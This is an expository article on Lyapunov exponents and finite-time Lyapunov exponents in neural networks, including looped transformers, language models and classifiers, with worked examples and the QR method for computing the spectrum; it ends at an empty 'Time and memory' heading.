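# Lyapunov exponents of neural networks: measuring and estimating sensitivity to small perturbations in repeated computation

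## What does a Lyapunov exponent measure?

A Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which a small change in the state of a repeated computation grows or shrinks. If the exponent is positive, two runs that start almost identically drift apart, because each step multiplies the gap between them by a factor that averages above one. If it is negative, the runs converge. Astronomers have long used the exponent to judge how far ahead they can predict the motion of planets. It applies to neural networks because many of them repeatedly run the same calculation on their own output.

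In general, a repeated computation can be written as a map, x(n+1) = f(x(n)), where the state x(n) is the vector of numbers carried from one step to the next and f is the rule that updates it. A trajectory is the sequence x(0), x(1), x(2), … that follows from one starting state. A fixed point is a state that f leaves unchanged, so that f(x) = x.

### Three networks that repeat a computation

In a recurrent network the units feed one another, and the state holds one number per unit. In *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, Clark (2026) studies the standard theoretical model, which Sompolinsky and colleagues introduced in the 1980s. It has N units with random connections. In its simplest form, the next value of unit i is Σ J(i,j) tanh(x(j)), a weighted sum over all units j, where x(j) is the current value of unit j and tanh squashes it into the range from −1 to 1. The weights J(i,j)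 are random numbers with standard deviation g/√N, so one parameter, the coupling strength g, sets how strongly the units influence each other. The network receives no outside input, so its state at one step determines all later states.

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, turn each piece of text (a token) into a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. An ordinary transformer uses each layer once, whereas a looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly to its hidden state before it gives an answer. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, write the loop as h(t+1) = Φ(h(t)), where h contains the vectors of all tokens. For example, if there are 20 tokens and each vector has 512 numbers, h has 10,240 numbers. Some designs also feed the prompt back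 in at every pass, which *Parcae* (2026) writes as h(t+1) = R(h(t), e), where e is the embedded prompt. Because e stays constant during the loop, this is still a map of h alone, but each prompt gives a different map and so potentially a different exponent.

Lyapunov exponents are harder to define for text generation. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again, so the state is the whole text so far. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, points out that this state gains a token at every step and so never returns to an earlier value, and that random sampling makes the process a Markov chain (a random process whose next step depends only on the present state) rather than a deterministic map. Two papers avoid the growth in different ways. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in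 reason*, treat generation as a deterministic map on a fixed-length window of hidden states, which drops its oldest entry whenever a new one arrives, and follow the newest token's hidden state as the trajectory. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, changes the generation loop. The model reads a fixed prompt and one extra input vector, which is then replaced by the probability-weighted average of all token vectors. The state therefore stays the same size, and in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, it is a single vector of 896 numbers. Jones notes that language models do not ordinarily write text this way.

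One can also follow a token from layer to layer through an ordinary transformer. Each layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step, and the run ends after between 6 and about 100 layers, by Farid's count. Only finite-time exponents, which are growth rates over a fixed number of steps, make sense here.

### From the Jacobian to the spectrum

The Jacobian M(n) is the matrix of derivatives of f at the state x(n). Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number after the step changes with the j-th number before it. By the chain rule, a tiny perturbation v becomes M(0)v after one step, M(1)M(0)v after two, and M(n−1)…M(1)M(0)v after n.

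For the simple recurrent network, M(n) is the weight matrix with each column multiplied by the slope of tanh at the current activity of the corresponding unit. When a unit's activity is large, whether positive or negative, this slope is nearly zero and the unit passes on almost none of a perturbation. The same weights can amplify a perturbation at one state and damp it at another, so the growth rate has to be an average over a trajectory.

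The eigenvalues of the separate Jacobians do not determine how a perturbation grows, because growth also depends on the order of the matrices and the directions they act on. For example, one matrix might send (0,1) to (2,0) and (1,0) to zero, while another sends (1,0) to (0,2) and (0,1) to zero. All eigenvalues of both matrices are zero, but applying them alternately to (0,1), starting with the first, doubles the perturbation at every step.

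The product of the Jacobians takes care of this. It deforms a tiny ball of starting states into an ellipsoid, and its singular values σ1 ≥ σ2 ≥ … ≥ σN are the factors by which the ball has stretched or shrunk along each axis of that ellipsoid. The Lyapunov exponents are the long-run rates

λi = lim (1/n) ln σi(n), as n → ∞.

The full ordered list of exponents is the Lyapunov spectrum, and λ1 is the largest Lyapunov exponent. A perturbation in a random direction nearly always has some component along the fastest-growing direction, and that component eventually dominates the others, so λ1 describes how a typical perturbation grows or shrinks. Clark divides by elapsed time instead of the number of steps, so his values need converting before they can be compared with rates per step.

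Wilkinson (2016), in *What are Lyapunov exponents, and why are they interesting?*, gives an example simple enough to check by hand. The map multiplies a point in the unit square by the matrix with rows (2,1) and (1,1), then wraps both coordinates around whenever they pass 1. The Jacobian is this matrix everywhere. Its eigenvalues are (3+√5)/2 ≈ 2.618 and the inverse of that number, so the exponents are about +0.96 and −0.96. After ten steps, a perturbation has grown about 15,000-fold along one direction and shrunk by the same factor along the other.

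The largest Lyapunov exponent gives the rate at which nearby states separate, while the full list of exponents, the spectrum, gives the growth of volumes (Engelken, Wolf and Abbott, 2020, *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*). The sum of the k largest exponents is the growth rate of a k-dimensional volume. The value of k at which this sum crosses zero estimates the dimension of the attractor, the set of states on which trajectories settle. For example, a made-up spectrum of 0.3, −0.1 and −0.8 has running sums of 0.3, 0.2 and −0.6. The sum crosses zero between k = 2 and k = 3, and linear interpolation gives an estimated dimension of 2 + 0.2/0.8 = 2.25. Under suitable conditions, the sum of the positive exponents equals the rate at which observing the motion provides information about the starting state that was too fine to observe at first.

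### What Oseledets' theorem guarantees

The definition doesn't guarantee that these averages converge, but Valery Oseledets proved in 1968 that they do under certain assumptions. The main one is that there is an invariant distribution of states, meaning that if you draw a state at random from the distribution and apply f once, the result has the same distribution. There is also a technical condition, which in Wilkinson's statement requires the logarithm of the size of the Jacobian to have a finite average. Then for almost every starting state drawn from that distribution, and for every nonzero perturbation, the growth rate converges to one of at most N values. The limit is the same for any fixed norm used to measure the perturbation's length.

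The exponents may depend on the starting state unless the distribution is ergodic, meaning that it does not split into separate parts that trajectories never leave. A network with two attractors, for example, has a separate spectrum for each.

The theorem guarantees that the averages converge only in the limit of infinite time. It doesn't bound how fast they converge, so it doesn't justify treating the average over fifty steps as the exponent.

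The three kinds of network differ in how well they meet the assumptions. The case is clearest for Jones's loop, where every state is a weighted average of a fixed set of token vectors, so trajectories never leave the region that those vectors span. For his smooth models, this is enough to prove that invariant distributions exist and that the exponents exist almost everywhere with respect to them, though some may equal minus infinity. For the random recurrent network, Clark assumes a single ergodic distribution, as numerical studies generally do. Whether looped transformers meet the assumptions depends on their design. Yang and colleagues find that the hidden state tends to grow without bound when normalization (rescaling vectors to a standard size) acts only inside the block and not on the running total. A trajectory that escapes to infinity has no invariant distribution to sample. The growing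 context in ordinary text generation causes a similar problem, and Farid notes that the usual results on stationary distributions do not apply directly.

### Negative, zero and positive exponents

The logistic map, x(n+1) = r x(n)(1 − x(n)), shows all the cases with a single number, x, between 0 and 1, as its state. Its Jacobian is the slope, r(1 − 2x), so the exponent is the average of ln |r(1 − 2x)| along the trajectory.

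At r = 2.5 almost every trajectory settles at the fixed point x = 0.6, where the slope is −0.5. Any small gap halves at each step, and the exponent is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. At r = 2 the fixed point is 0.5 and the slope there is zero, so the exponent is minus infinity. At r = 3 the slope at the fixed point reaches −1 and the exponent is zero. Above r = 3 the fixed point is unstable, and for slightly larger r the trajectory alternates between two values.

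With many dimensions, the size of the largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian at the fixed point replaces the slope. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) analyses the cases for looped networks. If the size is below 1, nearby states approach the fixed point exponentially fast. If it is above 1, almost every nearby state eventually leaves the neighbourhood, so in practice the network never reaches that fixed point. (If the point still attracts along some other directions, it is a saddle point.) If it is exactly 1, convergence is sub-exponential at best, and a network may need far more passes to reach the fixed point. Looped language models often reach a fixed point, according to *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026).

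A Lyapunov exponent describes the gap between trajectories, not the size of the states. An exponent of zero rules out only exponential growth and decay of that gap. In *Parcae*'s analysis, a common type of looped model without its nonlinear part reduces to h(t+1) = h(t) + e. Two trajectories of this map stay the same distance apart, so the exponent is zero, but each state grows without bound because every pass adds the same nonzero e.

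The same distinction explains why a positive exponent is not enough for chaos. The map x(n+1) = 2x(n) doubles every gap and has the exponent ln 2, but its trajectories grow without bound and are easy to predict. UC Santa Cruz's *Lyapunov exponents*, a set of course notes, defines a system as chaotic when its motion is bounded and at least one exponent is positive. In bounded motion, trajectories that stretch apart must fold back over each other, and this combination of stretching and folding makes the motion irregular. The definition still needs the word "typical", because at r = 4 the logistic map has a fixed point at 0 with slope 4, and a trajectory that starts exactly there has the exponent ln 4 but never moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Lyapunov Exponent* therefore lists non-repeating motion as a further condition in the usual definition. Chaos is then bounded,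 non-repeating motion in which typical tiny perturbations grow exponentially.

### The logistic map at r = 4

At r = 4, writing the state as x = sin²θ gives 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), so each step of the map doubles the angle θ. A small gap between two angles doubles too, so the exponent is exactly ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

Averaging the logarithm of the slope's size gives the same answer. The slope has size 4|cos 2θ|, and typical trajectories spread evenly over the angles. The average of ln |cos 2θ| over all angles is −ln 2, so the exponent is ln 4 − ln 2 = ln 2. Individual steps vary widely. Near x = 0 or 1, a step stretches a gap almost fourfold, while between 3/8 and 5/8 it shrinks the gap. A typical trajectory spends about 16% of its time in that middle zone.

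If two trajectories start 0.000001 apart, twenty doublings multiply the gap by 1,048,576. After about 20 steps the gap is therefore of order one, as large as the interval that contains the states, and it has to stop growing. This levelling off is called saturation. From then on, knowing one trajectory does not help in practice to predict the other.

### The prediction horizon

The calculation generalizes. If an initial error ε grows on average like ε·exp(λn), it reaches the largest tolerable error Δ when exp(λn) = Δ/ε, that is, after

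n = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε) steps.

This is the prediction horizon. It is inversely proportional to the exponent and grows only logarithmically with the precision of the starting state. For the logistic map, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about ten steps. Even the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic, around 10⁻¹⁶, ruins the prediction after about 53 steps. With an exponent of 0.01 per step, an error of one in a million takes about 1,400 steps to reach order one. Such an exponent is close to harmless in a computation that stops after 50 steps, even though it is positive.

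The formula seems to me defensible as a rough average over many typical pairs of states while the gaps are still small, and it works well for the logistic map at r = 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects any inference from the exponent to the growth of an actual error, because the exponent describes infinitesimal errors over infinite time, real errors are finite, and well-known chaotic systems have whole regions in which errors shrink for a while. This objection is right for a single pair of states. For example, 0.4999995 and 0.5000005 are one millionth apart, but the logistic map sends both to exactly the same value, so they never separate again.

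Errors can also grow when the exponent is negative. Clark mentions networks of spiking neurons with "stable chaos", in which infinitesimal perturbations die out but removing a single spike changes all the later activity.

### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function is a different concept from a Lyapunov exponent, despite the shared name. It is a function V(x) of the state that has its minimum at a fixed point and decreases at every step until the trajectory reaches that point. For x(n+1) = x(n)/2, V = x² works because it falls to a quarter of its value at each step. Finding such a function proves that the fixed point is stable for every starting state in the region where V keeps decreasing, without computing any trajectories.

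An exponent is a measured or calculated rate. It comes without any region of validity, and a negative value is not always a proof. In 1930 Oskar Perron constructed a system whose linearized equations have only negative exponents along a certain solution, although that solution is unstable. (At a fixed point of a smooth map, where the Jacobian is constant, this cannot happen.)

Jones's loop illustrates both ideas. Without the transformer, the averaged token vector goes straight back through the readout, and the loop follows the update rule of a modern Hopfield network, a model of associative memory. Each step lowers an energy, so that energy is a Lyapunov function and the loop cannot cycle or become chaotic. With the transformer, that guarantee no longer holds, and Jones measures positive exponents over finite runs at some settings.

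## What does an exponent mean when the computation stops after a few steps?

Many networks stop after a few dozen steps, far too soon for the infinite-time limit in the definition of a Lyapunov exponent. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent (FTLE) drops the limit. For a run of n steps from the state x(0) it is

λ(n) = (1/n) ln σ1(n),

where σ1(n) is again the largest singular value of the Jacobian product, and so the largest factor by which the run can stretch a tiny perturbation. An FTLE of 0.1 over 50 steps, for example, means that the worst-placed tiny perturbation grows by a factor of e⁵, or about 148.

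That statement about one run is exact even for a network that always stops after twelve layers and so has no long-run exponent to approximate.

### Starting state, horizon and direction

The FTLE depends on where the run starts. In the logistic map at r = 4, the one-step value is about +1.16 for states near 0.1 and −0.92 for states near 0.45, although typical trajectories from both places have the same long-run exponent, 0.69. These differences shrink as runs get longer, and the standard deviation of the FTLE across typical starting states falls from 0.91 after one step to 0.13 after ten. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (Jalan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same narrowing for chaotic systems in general.

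The measured rate also depends on which perturbation one follows. The largest singular value gives the growth along the direction that stretches most, and most perturbations grow less. If the state has 4,096 numbers, a random perturbation typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction. If stretching in all other directions is negligible, the random perturbation ends up about 64 times smaller than the worst case. This lowers the rate measured over n steps by (ln 64)/n, which is 0.13 per step over 32 steps but 4.2 over a single step.

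So two people can measure the same network, one with singular values and the other with random perturbations, and get different exponents without either making a mistake. Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, point out that the choice of initial perturbations hardly matters in the infinite-time limit but can matter a great deal in a short run. Jalan and colleagues instead follow one perturbed copy of the trajectory and average its one-step growth rates over a window.

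### A perturbation that grows before it shrinks

Suppose every step multiplies a perturbation by the matrix A with rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.5). The second component halves, while the first becomes half its old value plus four times the old value of the second. Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so the long-run rate is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 per step, and every perturbation eventually shrinks toward zero.

After n steps the matrix is 0.5ⁿ times the matrix with rows (1, 8n) and (0, 1), and its largest singular value is 0.5ⁿ(4n + √(16n² + 1)). The second number in the last column of the table is in different units.

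| Steps | Largest stretch | FTLE | FTLE in other units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.06 | +1.40 | −0.21 |
| 5 | 1.25 | +0.045 | −0.36 |
| 10 | 0.078 | −0.25 | −0.46 |
| 100 | 6 × 10⁻²⁸ | −0.63 | −0.65 |

The perturbation (0, 1) shows where the growth comes from. It becomes (4, 0.5) after one step, (4, 0.25) after two and (3, 0.125) after three. Each step adds a large multiple of the second number to the first, but the first adds nothing to the second, which keeps halving, so the growth cannot last. The perturbation (1, 0) halves from the first step because its second number is zero.

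This is non-normal transient growth. A matrix is normal if it has a full set of mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. If its eigenvalues are also all smaller than 1 in size, multiplying by it shrinks every perturbation at every step. The matrix A is non-normal because all its eigenvectors lie along one line, so its eigenvalues give the right long-run rate but don't usefully predict the first few steps. The correction to the FTLE shrinks only like (ln n)/n, and a little of it remains even after 100 steps.

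### Choosing other coordinates

The units of the state are often arbitrary, and over a short run they can change the sign of the exponent. Suppose we describe the state by y = Px instead of x, where P is a fixed invertible matrix. Each Jacobian M becomes PMP⁻¹. In the product over n steps, each P⁻¹ in the middle cancels with the P next to it, so the product J becomes PJP⁻¹.

The largest singular value of PJP⁻¹ is at most that of J times the condition number of P, which is the ratio of P's largest singular value to its smallest. The same argument in reverse gives the opposite bound. The FTLE can therefore shift by at most

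ln(condition number of P)/n

in either direction. Over long runs the ambiguity fades, which is why the long-run exponent does not depend on the coordinates.

For the last column of the table, P multiplies the second number by 8. The entry 4 in the matrix becomes 0.5, and every perturbation now shrinks at every step. The bound on the shift is (ln 8)/n, which is 2.08 after one step and 0.21 after ten. The actual shifts are 1.61 and 0.21.

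Changing the norm has a similar effect. Measuring a perturbation by its largest entry instead of its Euclidean length changes the growth factor by a factor of at most √N for a state of N numbers. With N = 4,096 and 32 steps, this can again change the FTLE by as much as 0.13 per step. A small positive FTLE over a few dozen steps is therefore weak evidence of instability unless there is a reason to prefer the coordinates used, such as the next part of the network taking its input in them.

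### Transient chaos

Transient chaos is chaotic behaviour that lasts for a limited time before the trajectory settles. Some looped models show it while solving puzzles. Like the matrix above, it can produce a positive FTLE over a short run and a negative one over a long run, but the mechanism is very different.

Jalan and colleagues explain a closely related case using the logistic map with r just above 4. States in a narrow gap around 0.5 map to values above 1, and the trajectory then diverges to minus infinity. Until a trajectory lands in the gap, it moves almost exactly as it would at r = 4, and small differences double on average at each step. The width of the gap grows like √(r − 4), so the average number of steps before a trajectory lands in it is proportional to 1/√(r − 4). With the constants included, this average is roughly π/√(r − 4), or about 314 steps at r = 4.0001 and 31 at r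 = 4.01.

A neural network's trajectory can settle instead of escaping. Jalan and colleagues describe a 400-unit reservoir computer, a recurrent network whose random internal connections stay fixed while only its readout is trained. It learned from logistic-map series with r between 3.92 and 3.95. Beyond r = 4, its trajectories end at one of two stable fixed points.

Non-normal growth can occur without chaos or nonlinearity. In the matrix example, the logarithm of the largest stretch rises by 1.4 in the first step and then falls. Throughout the chaotic transient, it rises by about 0.69 per step, so the stretch reaches about 10⁹⁰ after 300 steps. No sensible choice of units can remove growth that large, whereas multiplying one number by 8 removed all the growth in the matrix example.

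In a short run with many dimensions, however, growth rates alone may not distinguish the two. Suppose a made-up linear map on 100 numbers doubles each number and moves it one place to the left, dropping the first. A perturbation in the last place doubles for 99 steps and then disappears. All eigenvalues are zero and the long-run exponent is minus infinity, but over 32 steps the FTLE is exactly ln 2, the same as the exponent of the logistic map at r = 4. One has to look at the trajectories to tell the cases apart. In the linear map every trajectory reaches zero within 100 steps, while a chaotic one moves irregularly until it escapes or settles.

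### Network depth as time

In an ordinary feedforward network, each layer is one step with its own weights. There is no fixed point to approach, and the number of units may change from one layer to the next. The product of the layers' Jacobians still exists, and its largest singular value gives the largest factor by which the layers together can scale a tiny change in the input.

The bound on how much a change of coordinates can alter the exponent is weaker here, because a designer can rescale the state differently at each layer. Multiplying only the last layer's output by a positive constant c adds (ln c)/n to the finite-time Lyapunov exponent (FTLE) over n layers, and the next operation can undo the scaling without changing the network's final output.

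In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (2023), Storm, Linander and colleagues measured these exponents in small classifiers. They trained fully connected networks with tanh units. For each input, they multiplied the Jacobians of the hidden layers and took the largest singular value of the product. The corresponding singular vector gave the input direction that the network stretched most.

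Storm and colleagues' first task was to classify 40,000 points in a plane, with a circle separating the two classes. All the networks classified at least 98% correctly. When they mapped the FTLE over the plane, deep, narrow networks had ridges of large positive values along the circle. In the deepest networks, the direction of greatest stretching ran across the ridge. This is expected because a small move across the boundary has to change the output from one label to the other. Fluid dynamicists use similar ridges to find the lines that organize a flow.

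Greater depth sharpened the contrast, but the total stretching on the ridge, n·λ(n), levelled off in deep networks. The output only has to change by about 1 over the typical distance between neighbouring points of different classes, so separating them requires no further stretching. The exponent per layer on the ridge therefore falls roughly as one over the depth. A deeper network can have a smaller FTLE and be just as sensitive, so the total is better for comparing networks of different depths.

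Width had the opposite effect to depth. As Storm and colleagues added units to each layer, the ridges faded and the FTLE became nearly the same for all inputs. They attribute this to very wide layers spreading the inputs over so many dimensions that the output layer can separate the classes by itself. To test this, they froze the hidden layers of a two-layer network at random values and trained only the output weights. The error fell as the network became wider, but full training still gave a lower error.

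Storm and colleagues then trained a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 units each on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits. It reached 98.88% accuracy. The FTLE was small or negative for images in the middle of a digit's cluster and larger between clusters. Images with larger FTLEs had a higher error rate, and an ensemble of ten networks was less certain about them. They also altered an image of a 9 in small steps until it became a 4. The FTLE rose as the image approached the boundary and fell again on the other side.

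Training also moved the distribution of FTLEs towards a centre near zero. Storm and colleagues found this in networks with 8 hidden layers of 50 units, whether the initial random weights were small, medium or large. They attribute the shift to the ridges, because the trained network has positive exponents at the boundaries and negative exponents elsewhere.

Kuehn and Wöhrer also found a link between ridges and decision boundaries in neural ODEs, which treat depth as continuous time. Their two networks had to separate two interlocking crescents of points. In both, the ridge followed the decision boundary, but not perfectly, because the FTLE leaves out the final linear layer that turns the state into a label. In one network, the curved ridge took about half the run to appear, while the largest exponents came from the shortest horizons.

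They also found that the classification does not determine the exponents. When they retrained this network with a penalty on large FTLEs over the whole run, the largest exponent fell by a similar amount almost everywhere, but the class regions barely changed because the final layer compensated. A high FTLE is therefore much more informative when compared with the FTLEs of other inputs to the same network than as an absolute number.

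### Language models during training

Farid applied the FTLE to the layers of two small language models, Pythia-70M with 6 layers and Pythia-160M with 12. Both have public checkpoints from initialization to the end of training, at step 143,000. He treated each layer as a map on the vectors of a 16-token prompt and averaged over eight prompts. For single layers, he subtracted the logarithm of the growth in the vectors' own size, so a positive value means a perturbation can grow faster than the vectors themselves.

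Training made the individual layers much more expansive. The average exponent for a single layer rose from 0.75 to 2.32 in the smaller model and from 0.59 to 2.17 in the larger one. The FTLE of the whole stack changed far less, from 0.87 to about 1.1 in the smaller model and from 0.45 to 0.58 in the larger one. The smaller model's whole-stack FTLE had nearly reached its final level by step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through training, while the layers continued to change. The single-layer and whole-stack numbers are not directly comparable, because Farid did not subtract the growth of the state when calculating the whole-stack FTLE.

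He therefore also divided the logarithm of the stack's stretch by the sum of the raw logarithms for its layers. This ratio would be 1 if the direction each layer stretched most came out lined up with the direction the next layer stretched most. It fell from 0.67 to 0.36 in the smaller model and from 0.52 to 0.22 in the larger one.

At Pythia-160M's final value of 0.58 per layer, the most-amplified perturbation grows about 1,000-fold over twelve layers. Multiplying the layers' separate sensitivities would give a factor of more than 10¹³, which is far too high because the directions that each layer stretches most do not line up perfectly.

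The total stretching for Pythia-70M is about 700-fold, so the two models are closer in total than you would expect from their exponents per layer. Two small models and eight prompts are too few to tell whether this holds more widely.

### Exact Jacobians of larger models

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed the full Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. They passed the last token's vector through each layer without the preceding tokens, so their Jacobians don't capture how perturbations spread between tokens.

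They measured non-normality by comparing the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most with the 64 output directions it sends them to. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix, which is always normal. In Llama, unrelated directions would overlap by about 0.016, and the measured overlap rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29, so the early layers are strongly non-normal and the late ones much less so. The late layers look more symmetric mainly because they add a relatively small update to a vector that otherwise passes through unchanged. The update itself is strongly non-normal at every depth.

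Multiplying the Jacobians of all 32 Llama layers leaves very few directions in which a perturbation survives. The effective rank, which counts directions weighted by their share of the squared stretching, was 6.7 out of a possible 4,096 for Llama, and 5.9 for Gemma's 42 layers. In OLMo it fell from about 326 before training to about 42 at the end, so the narrowing comes from training.

Fernando and Guitchounts then tested whether non-normality causes the bottleneck. They split each layer's average Jacobian into a part that holds its eigenvalues and a part that holds its non-normality, then deleted the second part. The effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4 in Llama, from 55.5 to 314 in OLMo and from 5.9 to 39.3 in Gemma. As they gradually restored the deleted part, the overall size of the product grew by several orders of magnitude, although no layer's eigenvalues changed. This is the same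 effect as in the two-by-two matrix, but in thousands of dimensions. Over 32 layers, each tenfold increase in the product's largest singular value adds (ln 10)/32 ≈ 0.07 to the FTLE.

The structure that training produces also affects the effective rank. Replacing the non-normal part with random numbers of the same total size raised Llama's effective rank to 216. One weakness of the test is that a product of averaged Jacobians does not describe the path of any actual text through the model.

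Fernando and Guitchounts agree with Farid that neighbouring layers of trained models are poorly aligned, but their results differ on how training changes the alignment. Farid's ratio falls during training, whereas Fernando and Guitchounts found that the overlap between the leading output directions of each OLMo layer and the leading input directions of the next was at chance level before training and twice that afterwards. The two measures may capture different things. Most of OLMo's untrained layers are close to the identity matrix, so they stretch all directions about equally and have hardly any leading directions to align.

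## How is an exponent computed from a network's Jacobians?

One can multiply the Jacobians of a few dozen layers together and take the singular values of the product, as Storm and colleagues did for their classifiers. This fails over thousands of steps. The standard remedy, which Giancarlo Benettin and colleagues published in 1980, is to follow a set of vectors along the trajectory and repeatedly make them perpendicular.

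### Why the plain product fails

The matrix with rows (2,1) and (1,1) has exponents of about +0.96 and −0.96. The product of n copies grows about 2.6-fold per step, so it exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number after about 92 steps and the largest 64-bit one after about 737. To avoid this overflow, one can divide the product by its size whenever it gets large and add the logarithm of the divisor to a running total.

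Rescaling doesn't stop the columns of the product from turning towards the direction that grows fastest. After ten steps the columns are (10946, 6765) and (6765, 4181), and the angle between them is only about 10⁻⁸ radians. All the information about the second exponent is in that tiny difference. After 20 steps the larger singular value is more than 10¹⁶ times the smaller one, so the smaller one is lost to rounding errors in 64-bit arithmetic.

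Engelken and colleagues point out that the condition number of the Jacobian product grows exponentially with time, so the spectrum can't be computed directly from the definition. *Eigenvector Geometry as a New Route to Criticality in Random Multiplicative Systems* (2025) notes that the plain product can at best give the largest exponent, because it tracks growth along a single direction.

### The QR method

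A QR factorization writes a matrix as the product of Q, whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and R, which has only zeros below its diagonal. To find the k largest exponents of a network:

1. Run the network until its state has settled onto the attractor.
2. Choose k perpendicular vectors of length 1 and make them the columns of Q. Random ones will do.
3. At every step, multiply each column by the current Jacobian and advance the state.
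4. Every few steps, factorize the resulting matrix into a new Q and an R, and continue with the new Q.
5. Once the columns no longer depend on the initial choice, start adding the logarithms of R's diagonal entries to k running totals.
6. At the end, divide each total by the number of steps since the totals began.

The first diagonal entry of R is the length of the first column after stretching. Each later entry is the length of its column after removing the components along all earlier columns. The product of the first two entries is therefore the area of the parallelogram spanned by the first two columns, and the product of the first k entries is a k-dimensional volume. This volume grows exponentially at a rate equal to the sum of the k largest exponents, so subtracting the rate for k − 1 dimensions from the rate for k gives the kth exponent.

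The factorization changes the length of the first column but not its direction, so this column turns towards the fastest-growing direction, as it would in the plain product. The second column would do the same, but each factorization removes its component along the first, so it turns towards the fastest-growing direction that remains.

Benettin's group, and independently Shimada and Nagashima, made the vectors perpendicular with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which subtracts from each vector its components along the earlier ones. *The Lyapunov Characteristic Exponents and their computation* (2008) explains that this amounts to a QR factorization, although neither group called it that. *Improved Matlab code for Lyapunov exponents of fractional order systems* (2026) recommends a library QR routine instead, because classical Gram–Schmidt is less stable when the vectors are nearly dependent. Some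 routines return negative diagonal entries, so the logarithms must be taken of their absolute values.

The columns can be allowed to become closer to parallel between factorizations, as long as rounding errors stay small. Engelken and colleagues give a suitable interval as proportional to ln κ/(λ1 − λk), where κ is the largest acceptable condition number. For Wilkinson's matrix, a limit of one million allows about seven steps between factorizations.

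### One vector by hand

With a single vector, the method reduces to measuring the vector's length after each step, adding the logarithm of that length to the total, and scaling the vector back to length 1. Suppose the Jacobian is always the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 0.5), and the vector starts as (0, 1).

| Step | Vector before | Vector after | Stretch | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 1.118 | 0.11 |
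| 2 | (0.894, 0.447) | (2.236, 0.224) | 2.247 | 0.81 |
| 3 | (0.995, 0.100) | (2.090, 0.050) | 2.090 | 0.74 |

The vector turns towards (1, 0), which the matrix doubles, so the logarithms approach ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Their average after three steps is only 0.55. After a larger number of steps n, the average is very nearly 0.693 − 0.405/n, because the shortfall from the first step stays in the total.

A second vector, starting from (1, 0), needs no separate calculation here, because the matrix has determinant 1 and preserves areas, so the two diagonal entries of R always multiply to 1. The second column's logarithms are therefore −0.11, −0.81 and −0.74, and its exponent is −ln 2. In general, when k = N, the columns' totals must add up to the sum of the logarithms of the Jacobians' determinants, which is a useful check on a full spectrum.

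Over a short run, the QR average can be lower than the FTLE but never higher, because the FTLE is the rate for the most-stretched vector. The largest singular value of the product of three copies of this matrix is 9.57, which gives an FTLE of 0.75. The QR method gives 0.55 if its first vector is (0, 1) and 0.69 if it is (1, 0). *On the Stability of the Euler-Poisson Dark-Fluid Model* (2026), a cosmology paper, also distinguishes the two and notes that the QR values converge to the Lyapunov spectrum in the long run under the usual assumptions.

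### Warm-up

Warm-up removes the transients that occur while the state approaches the attractor and the columns of Q rotate toward their long-run directions. In the hand calculation, only the columns have to settle, and discarding the first ten steps reduces the error in the average after 100 steps from 0.004 to about 10⁻⁸.

*Sparse chaos in cortical circuits* (2024), on networks of spiking neurons, calls the values from this initial period meaningless because they are neither local nor finite-time exponents. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (Xie, Mihalas and Kuśmierz, 2025) advances only the network's state during warm-up, not the columns, which start turning at the first counted step. This makes little difference over a long run.

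When a looped model gives its answer after 32 passes, its whole run may be a transient, and discarding the first passes would discard part of the computation being studied. It is then better to multiply the 32 Jacobians together directly and take the singular values of the product, if 64-bit arithmetic can still resolve the singular values of interest.

### Jacobian-vector products

For a state of N numbers, the Jacobian M has N² entries, but the QR method only uses M to multiply vectors. The product Mv is the rate at which the output changes when the state moves in the direction v. *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* (2026) describes how forward-mode automatic differentiation computes Mv without forming M.

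For example, if the recurrent update is tanh(Wx), the program computes Wx and Wv for the state x and perturbation v, then multiplies each entry of Wv by the slope of tanh at the corresponding entry of Wx. Forward mode has a similar rule for every operation in a network. The state and the perturbation pass through the layers together, and the program can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them.

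One could also estimate Mv by running the network at x + hv and x − hv and dividing the difference between the outputs by 2h. The step h must be small enough for the network to be nearly linear but large enough to limit rounding errors. Jones measured this trade-off in his feedback loop at one state of Qwen2.5-0.5B, in eight random directions. Even with the best h for each direction, the estimates differed from the forward-mode results by a relative error of 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 5 × 10⁻⁹. An exact formula for the loop's derivative, which multiplies the network's Jacobian by a factor for the readout, agreed with forward mode to within a relative error of about 10⁻¹³.

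Hand-coded derivatives need a separate check. *Lyapunov exponents in constrained and unconstrained ordinary differential equations* suggests computing f(x + v) − f(x) − Mv, where M is the hand-coded Jacobian at x, for perturbations v of several sizes. Halving v should reduce this remainder about fourfold if M is correct, but usually only halves it if M contains a mistake.

### Time and memory

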